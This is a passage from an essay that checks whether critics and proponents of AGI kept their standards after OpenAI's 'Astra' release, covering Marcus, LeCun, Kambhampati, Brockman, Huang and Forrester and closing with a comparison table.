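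A prediction is vindicated only if it could have failed. Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older programs. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he describes using neural networks to recognise patterns and classical techniques to help with planning and reasoning. In the same post, he praises an experiment in which a network joined to a symbolic planner succeeded at the Tower of Hanoi, while networks without one failed as the puzzle grew.

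Astra's 99.9% doesn't clearly fit that description. The harness contained no planner, and Astra could not run code. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, a neural network invented the notation, updated it and planned with it. This supports Marcus's view that symbolic models of the world are useful for unfamiliar problems but, unless OpenAI added something it hasn't disclosed, counts against his claim that LLMs lack such models.

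Marcus's other statements stretch the idea further. He had already claimed vindication in 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. In a discussion at the World Science Festival, he said that the harness around a language model is symbolic AI because it uses loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. But all LLMs run inside ordinary software with loops and conditionals. If that is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, no success by an LLM could have proved him wrong.

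A stricter version of Marcus's claim could have been proved wrong, and still could be. Researchers could stop a model from writing symbolic notes, or detach its code interpreter, and measure how far its score falls on new games. If the score hardly changed, Marcus would be wrong about what makes these models work. His main question about Astra, how robust its model-building is, can also be tested. Before there was much evidence, he predicted that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

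### LeCun and Kambhampati

In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said that no text explains this, and that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn it. The example had failed by 2023, when GPT-4 was answering such questions correctly. LeCun still held that text alone can't produce human-level intelligence, but by 2024 he was stressing a different argument, that a young child takes in far more data through the eyes than an LLM gets from text. This newer argument may be right.

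Subbarao Kambhampati based his claim that LLMs can't plan on a test, Mystery Blocksworld, that existed before any model did well on it. When o1-preview solved about half of the disguised problems, he and his colleagues reported a large improvement and added longer problems and impossible ones. They kept the old test and published its results alongside the new ones, which is how a benchmark should develop. However, they also put reasoning models in a separate category, which allowed them to still title their paper *LLMs Still Can't Plan*.

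### AGI declared without a definition

Proponents should meet the same standard. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as Information Age reports. Speaking for himself in another interview, he said, "I do think we're there". On 6 September the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

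OpenAI's charter has defined AGI since 2018 as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could have tried to show that Astra meets this standard, but EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the company had published no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra's rating dropped by about 80 points on a version of that test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". A company is free to drop a bad definition, but Brockman relied on the term's prestige without saying what he meant by it.

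Huang's standard has changed repeatedly. In March 2024 he suggested that AI might pass every human test within five years, and said that the date of AGI depended on the definition. Two years later he told Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. R&D World reports that his working definition was an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero. By September he offered no definition.

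Huang also has an obvious interest in the answer. In his September post, he promised 400,000 more of the processors Nvidia sells, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution. Marcus correctly replied that Huang had supplied "no evidence and no definitions".

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, goes too far in the other direction. She told Information Age that she doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either.

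Forrester wrote down its criteria in advance, in August 2025, and now says that Astra meets them. A system at its first stage, "competent AGI", only has to work within a specific domain and under close supervision. Forrester's position is consistent, but its definition keeps very little of what "general" usually means.

The companies have forecast progress more accurately than their critics. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The main exception was company leaders, who were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when leaders promised something would arrive within six months, readers would have done well to expect it in six to 18 months. Accurate forecasts about the pace of progress don't show that Brockman or Huang is right about what to call the result.

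### The case that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more careful case in their early 2026 *Nature* essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. They argue that general intelligence requires breadth and enough depth, but not perfection or a human way of thinking. No person is good at everything, so in their view an AI shouldn't have to be. They also count success at the Turing test as evidence. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

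In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the people claiming success are the ones who moved the goalposts. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible ability across many environments, and that these people have weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or economic usefulness. They quote Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

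Turing's test is more than fifty years older than Legg and Hutter's definition, so Chen and his co-authors are not inventing a new standard. The economic definitions aren't recent either, since OpenAI's dates from 2018 and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed a test based on human jobs in 2005. People have disagreed about the goal from the start, and both sides can cite an old definition that supports their view.

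The reply's stronger point is that the same behaviour can come from different processes. Psychologists in the 1960s trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, and the birds also succeeded with new photographs. Nobody concluded that pigeons could reason about people in general. Similarly, solving new Sudoku grids doesn't show that a task-trained network can reason more generally.

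But the pigeon example works because the pigeons could do so little else, and finding that out takes more tests of behaviour, on tasks further from their training. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves ask for flexibility and reliability in the real world, which are also kinds of behaviour, but they never say how much would be enough. Similarly, they set aside AI's solutions to some of Paul Erdős's problems as recombinations of known techniques, without naming a result that would have impressed them. Models have since proved VP ≠ VNP and the Unique Games Conjecture, and the reply gives no criterion for deciding whether those proofs count.

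### Who kept their standard

In the table, "kept" means that someone applied the same standard after the event as before it. "Revised" means they openly changed the standard, and "replaced" means they switched to a new standard or argument without much acknowledgement.

| Who | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | A program that beats everyone at chess will be generally intelligent (1979) | Chess doesn't require thought (1996) | Revised |
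| Chollet | Average human skill at ARC would "quite possibly" be AGI (June 2024) | o3 is not AGI; AGI arrives when no task is easy for people and hard for AI (December 2024) | Revised |
| ARC Prize | A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 won't prove AGI (March 2026) | The same, with a failed hypothesis admitted (September 2026) | Kept |
| Marcus, on generalisation | Networks fail outside their training distribution (1998) | The robustness of Astra's abilities is the key question (2026) | Kept, but hard to test on LLMs |
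| Marcus, on world models | LLMs lack them (2022) | Astra builds them, which vindicates neurosymbolic AI (2026) | Replaced |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence of AGI (2024) | Undecided until the end of 2027 | Kept so far |
| Kambhampati | LLMs can't solve Mystery Blocksworld (2023) | Reasoning models partly can, and are a separate category (2024) | Test kept, category revised |
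| LeCun | No text-trained model will learn that objects move with a table (2022) | Text carries too little data compared with vision (2024) | Replaced |
| Brockman | OpenAI's charter: better than people at most valuable work (2018) | A personal judgement that "we're there" (2026) | Replaced |
| Huang | An agent that makes a short-lived billion-dollar app (March 2026) | No definition (September 2026) | Replaced |
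| Forrester | Three written criteria and four stages (2025) | Astra reaches the first stage (2026) | Kept, with a low bar |
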